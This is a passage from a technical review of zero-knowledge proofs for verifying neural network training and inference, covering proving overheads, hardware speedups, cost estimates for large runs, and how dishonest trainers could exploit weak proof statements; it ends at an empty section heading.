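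In the same year, Sun and colleagues built a prover for deep networks that runs on graphics processors, and tested it on an Nvidia A100. For a network with eight hidden layers, proving one training step on 64 CIFAR-10 pictures took 49 seconds without stacking. Stacking the layers within each step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps reduced it to an average of 0.84 seconds per step. Larger stacks made the proof smaller and quicker to check, but didn't make proving faster. They prove that the verifier has only a negligible probability of accepting a wrongly computed operation. The theorem assumes that ReLU is the only operation in the network that isn't plain arithmetic, so it doesn't cover networks that use softmax.

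Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) used recursion in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system, Kaizen, makes a GKR-style proof for each training step and combines it with the proof of all earlier steps. They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, in batches of 16 images. Each step took 15 minutes to prove, 24 times faster than with general-purpose recursive proofs. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported 22 minutes per step and a slightly smaller proof.

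| | Garg and colleagues | Sun and colleagues, 1,024 steps stacked | Abbaszadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | Fully connected, 10 million weights | VGG-11, 10 million weights |
| Time to prove | 70 minutes for the run, plus preparation | 0.86 seconds per step | 15 minutes per step |
| Time to check | 27 seconds for the run | 0.19 seconds per step | 0.13 seconds for the run |
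| Size | Under 350 MB for the run | 8.7 kB per step | 1.63 MB for the run |

Kaizen takes about a thousand times as long per step as the other system, although the two deep networks have about the same number of weights. One pass through 50,000 pictures takes about 33 days with Kaizen and 11 minutes with the other system. This gap is even larger than the gap per step because Kaizen uses smaller batches and so needs four times as many steps.

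The architecture explains a small part of this. The fully connected network uses each weight once per picture, so its forward pass takes about 10.5 million multiplications. VGG-11, a convolutional network, applies the same weights at many positions in the picture. The usual version for 32 × 32 pixel pictures has about 9 million weights and takes about 150 million multiplications. If Abbaszadeh and colleagues used pictures of that size, each of their steps took roughly four times as many multiplications as a step in Sun and colleagues' work, even with the smaller batches.

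Stacking matters much more. Kaizen proves one step at a time, so it is fairer to compare it with the 49 seconds that Sun and colleagues needed without stacking, which shrinks the gap from a factor of about 1,000 to about 18. Stacking saved so much time partly because graphics processors work most efficiently on large batches of identical calculations. Hardware differences may explain some of the remaining gap, but Kaizen's headline figure comes without a description of the machine.

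Kaizen's 15 minutes include proving that the previous proof was valid, so each new proof covers the whole run up to that point. The 0.86 seconds is one step's share of the time needed to make a proof that covers 1,024 steps. After 78,000 steps, a verifier using the system of Sun and colleagues would need about four hours to check about 680 MB of proofs and commitments. With Kaizen, the verifier would still check 1.63 MB in 0.13 seconds, but the prover would have spent more than two years making the proofs.

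Later work includes *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves training for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees and does not use a neural network. For language models, researchers have mostly proved narrower claims. Xia and colleagues list several systems for models with billions of weights, but some prove only inference, and those that deal with training cover only fine-tuning or the finished model's results on inputs chosen by an auditor. None of the listed systems proves the complete training of a large language model from random starting weights.

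## Why does proving cost so much more than training?

The proving overhead is the time needed to prove a computation divided by the time needed to run it. For language models, the best-documented figure comes from VeriLoRA, a prover for low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. According to its designers' figures, which Xia and colleagues report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step on one Nvidia A100 takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

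Xia and colleagues measured overheads of 5,000 to 11,100 times when they ran VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion weights, but these figures can't be right for a whole training step. The proof for 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, so an overhead of 11,100 times would mean that the step took 23 milliseconds without the proof. The forward pass alone needs about 29 trillion operations (two per weight and token), which would take at least 92 milliseconds on an A100, whose top speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At half that speed, the forward and backward passes together would take about 0.37 seconds, so the overhead would be about 700 times.

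Their overhead of 249 for zkLLM, a prover for inference, seems too low because it compares the 47.8 seconds needed to prove one layer with 0.19 seconds of ordinary computation, roughly the time for all 32 layers. For one layer, the ratio would be about 8,000. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* (2026), a review by an IT company, found a similar problem in another paper, which claimed an overhead of about 1,000 although its timings of 0.6 and 0.008 seconds give a ratio of 75. A thousand is therefore a reasonable round number for language models, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

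Checking the proof can also be slow. VeriLoRA's verifier took 40 seconds for the same fine-tuning step, about a hundred times as long as the step itself should take. A verifier with access to the data and weights could repeat the step instead, so a proof like this is mainly useful when the prover wants to keep them secret.

### Where the extra work comes from

Xia and colleagues identify four causes, the first of which is the arithmetic. Much of the speed of graphics processors in AI comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices of 8- or 16-bit numbers. Provers instead calculate with integers modulo a large prime. These integers are about 256 bits wide in systems based on elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits wide in some newer ones. To multiply two 256-bit numbers, a processor with 32-bit units splits each into eight pieces and performs 64 small multiplications, plus the reduction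 modulo the prime.

Until very recently, provers did this work on the chip's ordinary integer units and left the tensor cores idle. At the speed Xia and colleagues measured for those units, an A100 could do at most about 150 billion such multiplications per second, compared with 156 trillion 16-bit multiplications on its tensor cores. This thousandfold difference doesn't translate directly into overhead, because with sumcheck the prover doesn't have to repeat every multiplication in a matrix product, though it has plenty of other work to do.

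Much of that work comes from the size of the witness, which contains every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of the model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 TB of graphics memory in total, while the weights take 14 GB at two bytes each. The step still fits on an 80 GB card because VeriLoRA processes one layer at a time.

Attention is one reason the witness gets so large. In every layer, a language model compares each token with the others in several parallel "heads". With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 2,048 tokens, that makes 32 × 32 × 2,048², or about 4.3 billion values. Ordinary training software computes them in small blocks and never writes the full tables to the chip's main memory, but a prover has to account for every value. At 32 bytes each, they would take 137 GB, not counting the additional values needed for rounding and softmax.

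The prover also has to commit to this data, which takes much more work than plain hashing. In a hash-based scheme, it first encodes the data with an error-correcting code and then builds a Merkle tree over the result. The scheme described earlier took 463 seconds to commit to one polynomial and produce a proof about it, handling about 1.1 GB of data. A single processor core could hash that much data directly in about one second.

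Finally, the data has to fit into memory. For a model with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, one fine-tuning step used 56 GB at its peak, too much for a 40 GB card. On an 80 GB card, the proof took 327 seconds. The main processor's memory can also run out. DeepProve, another inference prover, needed 60 GB of main memory for a model with only 0.27 billion weights and 64 tokens, and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens.

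When the data fit in memory, moving it took at most 8% of the proving time in Xia and colleagues' measurements. So far, memory mainly limits what can be proved at all. A prover can work around this limit by splitting the witness and reloading the pieces, but then it spends more time on transfers.

### No single operation dominates

If most of the time went to one operation, a faster method or a special chip for that operation would solve much of the problem. Xia and colleagues timed six public provers to find out. Five of them gave these results:

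| Prover | What it proved | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning step, 7 billion weights, 64 tokens | Opening commitments, 47% |
| zkLLM | One layer of inference, 7 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments, 36% |
| zkLLM | The same with 2,048 tokens | Computing the witness, 44% |
| DeepProve | Inference, 0.27 billion weights | Lookups and sumcheck combined, 45–63% |
| Expander | One block of a language model | Sumcheck, 80–85% |
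| ZKTorch | Two fully connected layers | Making commitments, 56% |

The sixth, VeriDP, handles only small networks and spends almost no time on commitments. The provers differ in security level, number format and hardware, so the shares are more informative than the absolute times would be.

Even within one prover, the breakdown of proving time depends on input length. VeriLoRA takes about 11.5 seconds to open the fixed weights of the model with 7 billion weights, whether the input has 64 tokens or 2,048, but the time to open the intermediate values grows from 6 to 55 seconds. At 2,048 tokens, all openings together make up only 26% of the proving time, less than lookups do. Longer inputs also spread the work on the weights over more tokens, so the proving time per token falls from 0.59 to 0.12 seconds.

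An optimization that saves a lot of time for one prover may therefore do little for another. In zkLLM at 2,048 tokens, opening commitments takes 25.5% of proving time, so even a chip that opened them instantly would make the whole proof only 1.34 times faster. If everything except the witness computation were instant, the proof would be only 2.3 times faster.

### What better software and special chips have achieved

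Xia and colleagues also tried to speed up zkLLM with four changes to its software. Keeping the program running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate data on the graphics card instead of writing it to disk saved 1.3 seconds. The other two changes made it slower. Switching to a usually faster method for elliptic-curve sums added 1.3 seconds because many of the sums were too small to benefit, and computing the witness in integers added 2.2 seconds. Together, the four changes reduced the total time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

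The last of these changes had saved 4.8 seconds on a different server, so its effect depends heavily on the machine. This one sequence of changes to one program shows that developers have to time the complete proof after each change, but it doesn't show how fast the software could become.

Special hardware has produced more impressive numbers, but mostly for individual operations. Three of the twenty designs in the review show how much of the gain can disappear:

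| Design | Speed-up of one operation | Speed-up of the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chimera, software for graphics processors | 8 times for sumcheck | 1.27–1.64 times |
| A commitment accelerator on a reconfigurable chip | Up to 264 times for commitments | 3.85 times |
| PipeZK, a custom chip | Up to 198 times for converting polynomials, 78 times for curve sums | 5–10 times |

Chimera's results are roughly what we would expect if sumcheck originally took between a quarter and half of the proving time. Once sumcheck is fast, commitments take most of the remaining time.

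Some custom chips accelerate nearly the entire proof. NoCap and zkPHIRE are on average 586 and 1,486 times as fast as ordinary server processors. But language-model provers already run mostly on graphics processors, so speedups over those are more relevant. Two other chips, SZKP and UniZK, are about 12 and 46 times as fast as graphics processors. If a 46-fold speedup carried over to a prover with a 1,000-fold overhead, the overhead would still be about 22-fold.

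These gains may not carry over. Only three of the twenty designs were tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional. Nine focus on polynomial conversion or elliptic-curve sums, whereas provers for large models rely mainly on sumcheck and lookups. The largest generic tests had about $2^{30}$ constraints, the equations a proof has to satisfy. One forward pass of a model with 7 billion weights over 2,048 tokens involves about $10^{13}$ multiplications. Proof systems also change within a few years, so a chip built for one of them may be obsolete before it goes on sale.

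Using the tensor cores in existing chips avoids that risk. The TensorZKP system splits large field elements into small numbers that tensor cores can multiply, and reportedly generates proofs 36 times as fast as a conventional program for graphics processors. Its designers didn't test it on a neural network.

### What the overhead means for a whole run

Two rough calculations show what current overheads would mean for complete training runs. They are illustrations, because nobody has made either proof.

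The first is for a small image classifier. Training on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 takes 391 steps per epoch if the last, smaller batch counts as a step, so 200 epochs take 78,200 steps. Kaizen, the recursive prover by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, needs 15 minutes per step for a network with 10 million weights:

$$78{,}200 \times 15 \text{ minutes} \approx 815 \text{ days}$$

This estimate is too optimistic because the proving time of 15 minutes per step is for batches of 16. At that batch size, the network would see each picture only 25 times in 78,200 steps. It would need 625,000 steps to see each picture 200 times, and proving them would take almost 18 years. Larger batches would shorten this only if proving time grew more slowly than the batch size. Ordinary training of such a network takes well under an hour on one modern graphics processor.

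The largest language models are at the other end of the scale. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations by outside estimates. If an Nvidia H100 sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, 100,000 of them would need about 145 days for this. If proving takes 1,000 times as long as training, the same chips would need about 400 years for the proof. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, training would cost about 700 million dollars and the proof about 700 billion.

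*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a much higher estimate of the overhead, about 500,000 times. At that overhead, the proof would take roughly 200,000 years.

The figure of 1,000 comes from low-rank fine-tuning, and the figure for full training might be higher or lower. In full training, all the weights change at every step, so the prover can't reuse a commitment to fixed weights. But large runs process millions of tokens per step, so the work on the weights is divided among far more than 2,048 tokens.

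The total computation needed to prove every training step grows with the length of the run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving a single forward evaluation of the finished model, but that proof doesn't establish that the training steps took place.

### Waiting time and total work

A trainer can't start a step until the previous one has produced its weights. Once training is over, a prover doesn't have to wait in this way, because it can reload or recompute the values from any part of the run. The stacking method of Sun and colleagues uses this. Abbaszadeh and colleagues originally extended one proof step by step, but in the later version of their paper they also test tree-shaped recursion. If each proof merges two earlier ones, as in a Merkle tree, the proofs for 78,200 steps need 17 rounds of merging, and the merges within a round can run on different machines at the same time.

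Using 100 machines could cut the 815 days in the first calculation to little more than eight. The machines would still do 815 days of work in total, plus the merging, and use at least as much electricity. An owner might be willing to pay for that for a small network. But finishing the Grok 4 proof in 145 days would take 100 million H100s, so parallel proving doesn't help much when the total amount of work is the problem.

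An auditor who wants to stop a run that breaks the rules has little use for a proof that arrives after the model's release. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof requiring seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors would take about 25 minutes on 16,384. In both cases, the proof would use about 7,000 processor-hours and cost about $14,000.

### Can the gap close?

There is no known reason why proving must always take a thousand times as long as computing. For matrix products, the work of proving can grow more slowly than the work of multiplying. Multiplying an $a \times n$ matrix by an $n \times b$ matrix in the ordinary way takes $a \cdot n \cdot b$ multiplications, but *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof whose number of constraints grows only with $an + nb$.

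Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion weights, has weight matrices of 16,384 by 16,384. Applying one to 2,048 tokens takes about 550 billion multiplications, while $an + nb$ is about 300 million. Proving the product would therefore take no longer than computing it, even if each unit of $an + nb$ took 1,800 times as long as an ordinary multiplication. This advantage grows with the size of the matrices, but it doesn't extend to lookups, rounding and commitments, which make up much of the measured proving time.

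Changing the number format could also reduce the prover's work. If a developer trained the model in suitable integers from the start, training itself could produce the witness on fast matrix circuits, and the prover wouldn't have to recompute everything. Xia and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such formats preserve accuracy in training. Gensyn's Open-1B is encouraging despite a small loss of quality, but it is far smaller than the leading models.

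Provers for inference have become much faster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed about an hour to prove an inference with GPT-2. According to Xia and colleagues, a 2025 prover designed for language models needed 21.8 seconds. That was about 0.68 seconds per token, and a 2026 system takes about 0.30. The hardware and input lengths differ, but replacing a general-purpose method seems to have brought a very large gain, and the gain since then has been much smaller.

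Attestable, a start-up, claims far more. It reports proving 53 tokens per second on one H100 for Gemma 4, a language model with 31 billion weights. At the speed assumed above, the same chip could run a forward pass on roughly 6,500 tokens per second, so proving would take about 120 times as long as the forward pass alone. noze points out that the company calls these alpha results and hasn't published the proof system, the proving time or the memory requirement. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test yet. The claim also covers only inference, which has no backward pass or weight updates.

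To judge whether progress is fast enough, suppose the overhead is $X$ today and should fall to $Y$ in $t$ years. It then has to shrink each year by a factor of

$$r = \left(\frac{X}{Y}\right)^{1/t}$$

The table uses two targets, a proof that takes as much work as training and one that takes a tenth as much.

| Overhead today | Equal to training in 5 years | A tenth in 5 years | Equal to training in 10 years | A tenth in 10 years |
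|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 times a year | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 500,000 | 13.8 times a year | 21.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

If proving takes 1,000 times as much work as training, halving that overhead every year would make the two equal in about a decade. This is conceivable if provers make good use of tensor cores, smaller fields and integer training, but no published series of measurements for training proofs shows such a steady decline. Faster chips reduce the overhead only if they speed up proving more than training. Even at equality, proving would double the bill for a large run, which few developers would accept voluntarily.

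Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are the most optimistic that proofs can become practical for the largest models. They think a working prototype could exist within about 36 months and would add only about 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly from making the run exactly repeatable. Their proof would also cover the floating-point calculations the chips carry out, so developers wouldn't have to convert them to integers.

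But their plan does not use Freivalds' fast check for matrix products, because in floating point the two sides of the comparison round differently even when the product is correct. Their prover would instead check individual multiplications and additions, at about 90 constraints for each pair. They assume that a graphics processor can prove a million constraints per second, or about 11,000 such pairs. During training, an H100 at the speed assumed above carries out about 200 trillion pairs per second. Proving everything this way would therefore have an overhead factor of about 18 billion, far higher than that of existing integer provers.

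Sampling reduces the computation needed for the proof. The auditor picks 4,605 random entries from each matrix product, and the prover proves only those. For a step of Llama 3.1 with 2,048 tokens, this takes about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ constraints, or seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors. Without sampling, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate $5.5 \times 10^{18}$ constraints, which would take 174 years. A lower estimate, which counts 90 constraints for each multiplication in the forward and backward pass, is about $2.2 \times 10^{17}$, which would take seven years. The real model was trained on millions of tokens per step, far more than the 2,048 used in these estimates.

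The auditor would request proofs for only a small fraction of the steps, and often for only part of a step. In one example, about 10,600 requests over a 100,000-step run cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in its original floating-point format. They call this proof the riskiest part of the plan and have set a network with a million weights as the first goal. They also hope that a version of sumcheck that tolerates small rounding errors could reduce the main overhead by another factor of 10 to 100.

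Even if all of this works, the sampled proof guarantees less than a proof of the whole computation. The chance of missing every wrong entry in a checked matrix is about $10^{-20}$ if at least 1% of the entries are wrong, but 63% if only one in 10,000 is wrong.

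## What can be proved more cheaply, and what is given up?

A developer can prove a smaller claim completely instead of proving random pieces of a full training run. It can prove a short fine-tuning run on an existing model, or prove something about the finished model without proving the training steps. Both options take much less computation, but each leaves a dishonest trainer some way to cheat, and some published timings cover less than they seem to.

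### Proving only the fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. Where the original model multiplies by a matrix $W$, the fine-tuned one multiplies by

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they have only 65,536 weights. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

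The prover can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse that commitment at every step. It also has fewer matrix products to prove. An ordinary layer needs one product to compute its output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient for its own weights. A frozen layer doesn't need the last of these.

With LoRA adapters in every layer, the prover still has to account for the whole forward pass and the backpropagation of error to the first layer, including the other two matrix products, attention and softmax. LoRA can therefore cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of hundreds or thousands while removing only about a third of the matrix products.

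*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the prover that the previous section called VeriLoRA. In each layer, only the matrix that produces the "values" in attention has an adapter. The prover uses sumchecks for the matrix products and lookup tables for the other operations. For softmax, it splits each input into five parts, each with its own table of 65,536 rows.

On one Nvidia A100, proving a training step took between 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times leave out the commitments, which took longer than the proofs:

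| Model | Proof | Commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion weights | 122 s | 156 s | 278 s |
| OPT, 13 billion weights | 249 s | 554 s | 803 s |

Liao and colleagues say the prover must make new commitments at every step because the intermediate values they cover change each time. Each step also trained on a single example. At these speeds, proving 1,000 such steps would take about three days for the smaller model and nine for the larger one. That is slow but possible, whereas nobody could prove the original training of either model this way.

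Verification took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step. The system doesn't merge the proofs of different steps, so a verifier would need up to about an hour for 1,000 steps. For the model with 7 billion weights, Liao and colleagues report 2.2 seconds, while Xia and colleagues measured 40 seconds with 2,048 tokens. Liao and colleagues don't say how many tokens their example had, which may explain part of the difference.

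Their equations for the backward pass also omit a term for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input directly to its output and carries part of the gradient. This may be only a mistake in the write-up. But if the program follows the equations, the proof certifies a different update from the one that ordinary training software computes.

A proof of fine-tuning does not show how the base model was trained. A developer could do the forbidden training first, call the result the base model, and then prove a few harmless steps. Since the proof can keep the base weights secret, the verifier must check that the commitment belongs to a known public model. The verifier must also check the starting values of $A$ and $B$, since they could carry over the results of an undeclared run.

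### A faster claim that is hard to assess

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much better figures. Its proof covers both the choice of batches from a committed dataset and the updates, including the running averages in AdamW, a variant of Adam. It can also show that the run respected quotas, such as a limit on medical examples per epoch. With 2,048 tokens, proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 at rank 16. Recursion merges all the steps into a single proof of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in 0.2 seconds.

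The paper doesn't give the base model or its number of weights, so these times can't be compared with anyone else's. They also fit poorly with how LoRA works. Doubling the rank from 8 to 16 added 14.4 seconds. If the adapters' time is proportional to the rank, only 2.4 seconds remain for everything else, including the forward and backward passes through the frozen model, which took Liao and colleagues minutes.

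The timings are also based on 10,000 steps per epoch, but the main dataset has 200,000 examples and the batch size is 64, which makes 3,125. The reference list misnames Kaizen's designers. Until someone repeats the experiment on a named model, the figures are weak evidence that proofs of fine-tuning have become this fast.

The protocol also brings back a tolerance, because the prover approximates softmax and rounds to fixed-point numbers. The verifier accepts each new weight if it lies within $\tau$ of the correct value, where $\tau$ is about 0.003 by default. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a typical learning rate for LoRA is 0.0001, so the permitted error would be about thirty times the size of an honest update.

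A dishonest trainer could therefore ignore the gradient and move each adapter weight towards any target by up to 0.003 per step. Over 3,125 steps that adds up to more than 9, far more than an attacker would need. Enforcing the limits at every step doesn't stop small errors from accumulating in one direction, although the designers argue that it prevents cheaters from exploiting the approximations. The straight-line spoof against Proof-of-Learning used the same weakness. A much smaller $\tau$ would fix it, but would require a more accurate and slower proof.

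### Proving the result instead of the path

For some simple models, every honest training run ends with nearly the same parameters, so a proof can skip the training steps. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues have the prover show instead that the committed model is close to the best possible model for the committed data.

They were partly responding to a weakness in proofs of the training path. A trainer can try many random seeds and prove only the run it likes best. To measure the effect, they trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds. By choosing among them, a trainer could flip up to 13.4% of the confident predictions. A prediction counted as confident if its probability was at least 0.55, so many of these may have been close calls.

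Nobody can compute the best model $w^*$ exactly, so the prover has to bound the distance to it indirectly. The method requires a loss that is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a certain parabola in every direction. At the lowest point the gradient is zero. Moving away from that point by one unit changes the gradient by at least $m$, where $m$ measures the minimum curvature. A small gradient therefore guarantees that the lowest point is near:

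$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}{m}$$

In general $m$ is also unknown. But trainers often keep the weights small by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss, a technique called regularisation. If the original loss is convex, this penalty guarantees a curvature of at least $\lambda$, so the prover can use $\lambda$, which is known, in place of $m$.

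If $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the gradient has a length of 0.001, the model lies within 0.004 of the best one. For logistic regression, Tan and colleagues prove that the predicted probability differs from the best model's by at most $0.25 \cdot \lVert x \rVert$ times this distance, where $x$ is the input. For an input of length 1, the difference is therefore at most 0.001, whichever seed is chosen.

The prover proves only one gradient calculation over the whole dataset, however many steps the training took. The training can run on any hardware with ordinary floating-point numbers, because the proof concerns only its result. Tan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with logistic regression and support vector machines, another simple type of classifier. The calculation to be proved was up to 246 times smaller than in a proof of every training step when written as operations on single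 bits, but only up to 5 times smaller when written in field arithmetic.

This proof ties the model to the data more tightly than a proof of the training path does, since the trainer has no seed or batch order to choose. It doesn't show that the prover did any training, because someone who steals both the model and the data can make the same proof. A trainer can also select or invent data whose best model has the properties they want. The penalty $\lambda$ needs a public limit, because a large penalty tightens the bound but makes the model worse.

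### Why this does not work for deep networks

A strongly convex loss has exactly one lowest point, but the loss of a deep network has many. If the best network has two different neurons in the same layer, swapping them gives different weights with the same loss. The swap doesn't change the norm of the weight vector either, so regularisation can't leave a single lowest point unless the penalty is large enough to make the neurons identical, for example by pushing all the weights to zero.

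For a deep network, a small gradient is also poor evidence of training. If all the weights are zero in a network of several fully connected layers with ReLU and no constant terms, no signal gets through in either direction. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the network would pass the test without having learned anything.

Tan and colleagues point to research that reformulates the training of some neural networks as convex problems, including certain convolutional networks and networks with attention. These results apply to particular architectures with regularised training, and they don't make the usual loss of a large language model convex. Tan and colleagues' experiments include no neural networks, so their method remains a good solution only for simple models.

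### Proving a property of a committed model

A prover can also give up any claim about training and prove how well the finished model performs. *zkLLMPoT* does this for language models. The trainer must not see the test in advance, so the protocol fixes the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the average loss on text, and the range of results it will accept.
2. The trainer fixes the calculation to be proved and commits to the weights.
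3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on these texts and commits to the result and to the intermediate values.
5. The trainer proves, layer by layer from the output back to the input, that the committed weights give this result.
6. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the result lies in the agreed range.

For the four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the chance that the auditor accepts a false result is provably at most about $2^{-127}$ under standard cryptographic assumptions. The auditor knows the test texts and the proof hides the weights, so the trainer can show a good result without revealing the model.

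The auditor can use the same proof to compare how well a model serves two groups of people, by sending texts from each group and taking the difference in loss. The auditor can also use it to look for signs that the model has memorised a particular document, by checking whether the loss on that document is unusually low. A low loss only hints at memorisation, since a model can also predict a text well because the text is easy or resembles others.

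The reported proving time for an input of 512 tokens is 41 to 59 seconds for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are estimates, because nobody timed a complete proof of a real model. The designers timed individual operations on an A100, using made-up numbers in tensors of the right size, and added up the results. For some operations, they estimated the time from measurements at other sizes. Softmax accounts for 56–64% of the total in the four smaller models.

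Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for those four models. This time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with 13 billion would need about half an hour. The trainer commits only once per model and can reuse the commitment in later audits. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

This proof takes no less computation per operation than other proofs for language models. An A100 running at half its top speed could process 512 tokens with the largest model in less than a tenth of a second, so proving takes roughly 1,500 times as long. It saves computation only because it covers one forward pass, while a proof of training would have to cover every training step.

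A single test of 512 tokens also gives only a rough measurement. If the loss per token had a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens were independent, the average loss would have a standard error of about 0.09. That is small enough to confirm a large effect, such as the designers' example of a model whose loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99 after training on such text. To reduce the error to 0.01, the auditor would need about 40,000 tokens, or 78 proofs. At 50 seconds each, these would take a little over an hour, which is still manageable.

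The proof establishes nothing about how the model was trained, as its designers acknowledge when they contrast it with a proof of training. A thief could commit to stolen weights and pass, as could a developer who trained on forbidden data or used ten times the permitted computation. The auditor would also miss a backdoor unless the test happened to include its trigger. Committing first stops the trainer from fitting the model to the particular test texts, but the trainer still knows what the auditor will measure and can train for that in general.

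The test also covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers. Customers of an online service can't tell whether their answers come from this copy unless the service also proves that they do.

*zkLLMPoT* compares its speed with that of ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The comparison is misleading because the ZkAudit figure, 328 seconds, is for proving one training step of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million weights. The proof was only 9 kB, but proving 1,000 steps at that speed would take almost four days. ZkAudit thus proves more than *zkLLMPoT* does, but about a much smaller model. *zkLLMPoT* also groups ZkAudit with methods that expose the data and weights or require someone to repeat the training, which contradicts both the title of the ZkAudit paper and the proof size that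 *zkLLMPoT* lists for it.

### Allowing for rounding errors in the proof

All the proofs in this section use integer arithmetic, and much of the computation goes into handling rounding. A proof that accepted approximate results could avoid some of that computation and might cover the floating-point calculations that developers already use. However, it is hard to allow honest rounding errors without also letting a cheater introduce deliberate errors of the same size.

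Tan and colleagues use intervals to handle rounding. The proof records a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. For example, multiplying a number between 0.49 and 0.51 by one between 1.99 and 2.01 gives a result between 0.9751 and 1.0251. The true value always stays inside the interval, so rounding can make the final bound looser but never false. In their tests, this added only about 0.001 to the bound. The intervals widen with each operation, which does little harm in the short calculation for logistic regression, but they could become too wide to be useful in a network with dozens of layers.

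*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* studies interactive proofs in which the sumcheck protocol itself tolerates small errors. In the earlier example of a false sum, the cheater claimed 18 instead of 17 and sent the line $8 + 2x$ instead of $8 + x$. Tolerating small errors makes such cheating harder to catch, because a verifier working with real numbers has to accept any difference below some threshold, while one working with integers modulo a large prime can reject any difference regardless of size.

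If the verifier picks its random numbers between 0 and 1, the cheater's error shrinks every round. For example, picking 0.3 and then 0.2 reduces an error of 1 to 0.3 and then to 0.06. After ten rounds, which cover a sum of 1,024 terms, the error has a 50% chance of being less than 1/15,000 of its original size. After thirty rounds, which cover a billion terms, it has the same chance of being less than about one 8-trillionth. A 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits, so the verifier couldn't distinguish an error that small from honest rounding. Picking random numbers from a wider range would keep the cheater's error larger, but it would also increase rounding errors.

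An approximate sumcheck can therefore show that a total is roughly right, but it may miss a single wrong term that the exact protocol would catch. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers can double an error, an error of one millionth at the input could reach about 4,300 at the output. The prover would need 32 more bits of precision to offset this growth, and more for a deeper network.

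The speedup this could bring is uncertain, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope for a gain of 10 to 100 times but have not measured it.

The table compares the shortcuts. The costs are for different models and hardware, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What it proves | Reported cost | What a dishonest trainer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Every LoRA step from a committed base model | 278–803 s per step on one example, with commitments | Do the forbidden training before the fine-tuning |
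| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | The same, with batches from a committed dataset | 17–31 s per step, for an unnamed model | The same, and steer the weights within the tolerance |
| Tan and colleagues | The model is close to the best one for the committed data, if the loss is strongly convex | Up to 246 times less to prove than for all the steps | Choose data that lead to the model it wants |
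| ZkAudit | Training steps of a small network | 328 s per step with 3.5 million weights | Choose the data or the seed |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The model's result on texts the auditor chose | 41–131 s per 512 tokens, plus commitments | Use stolen weights, forbidden data or undeclared training |
| Approximate sumcheck | A result is correct within a threshold | Not yet shown for a language model's backward pass | Hide errors below the threshold |

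## What can still go wrong when a proof is valid?

If the proof system is secure, a valid proof establishes that the prover's committed values satisfy certain equations. People who rely on the proof usually want to know more, such as whether an insurer's model judges claims correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes a similar distinction for automated decisions in general, where a certificate can guarantee that an output came from running a given program on a given input, but not that the program does what its users intended.

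Even when a proof is valid, the statement it proves may be too weak, the equations may not express that statement correctly, the prover may derive its challenges badly, or the company may deploy a different model from the certified one.

### A true statement that is too weak

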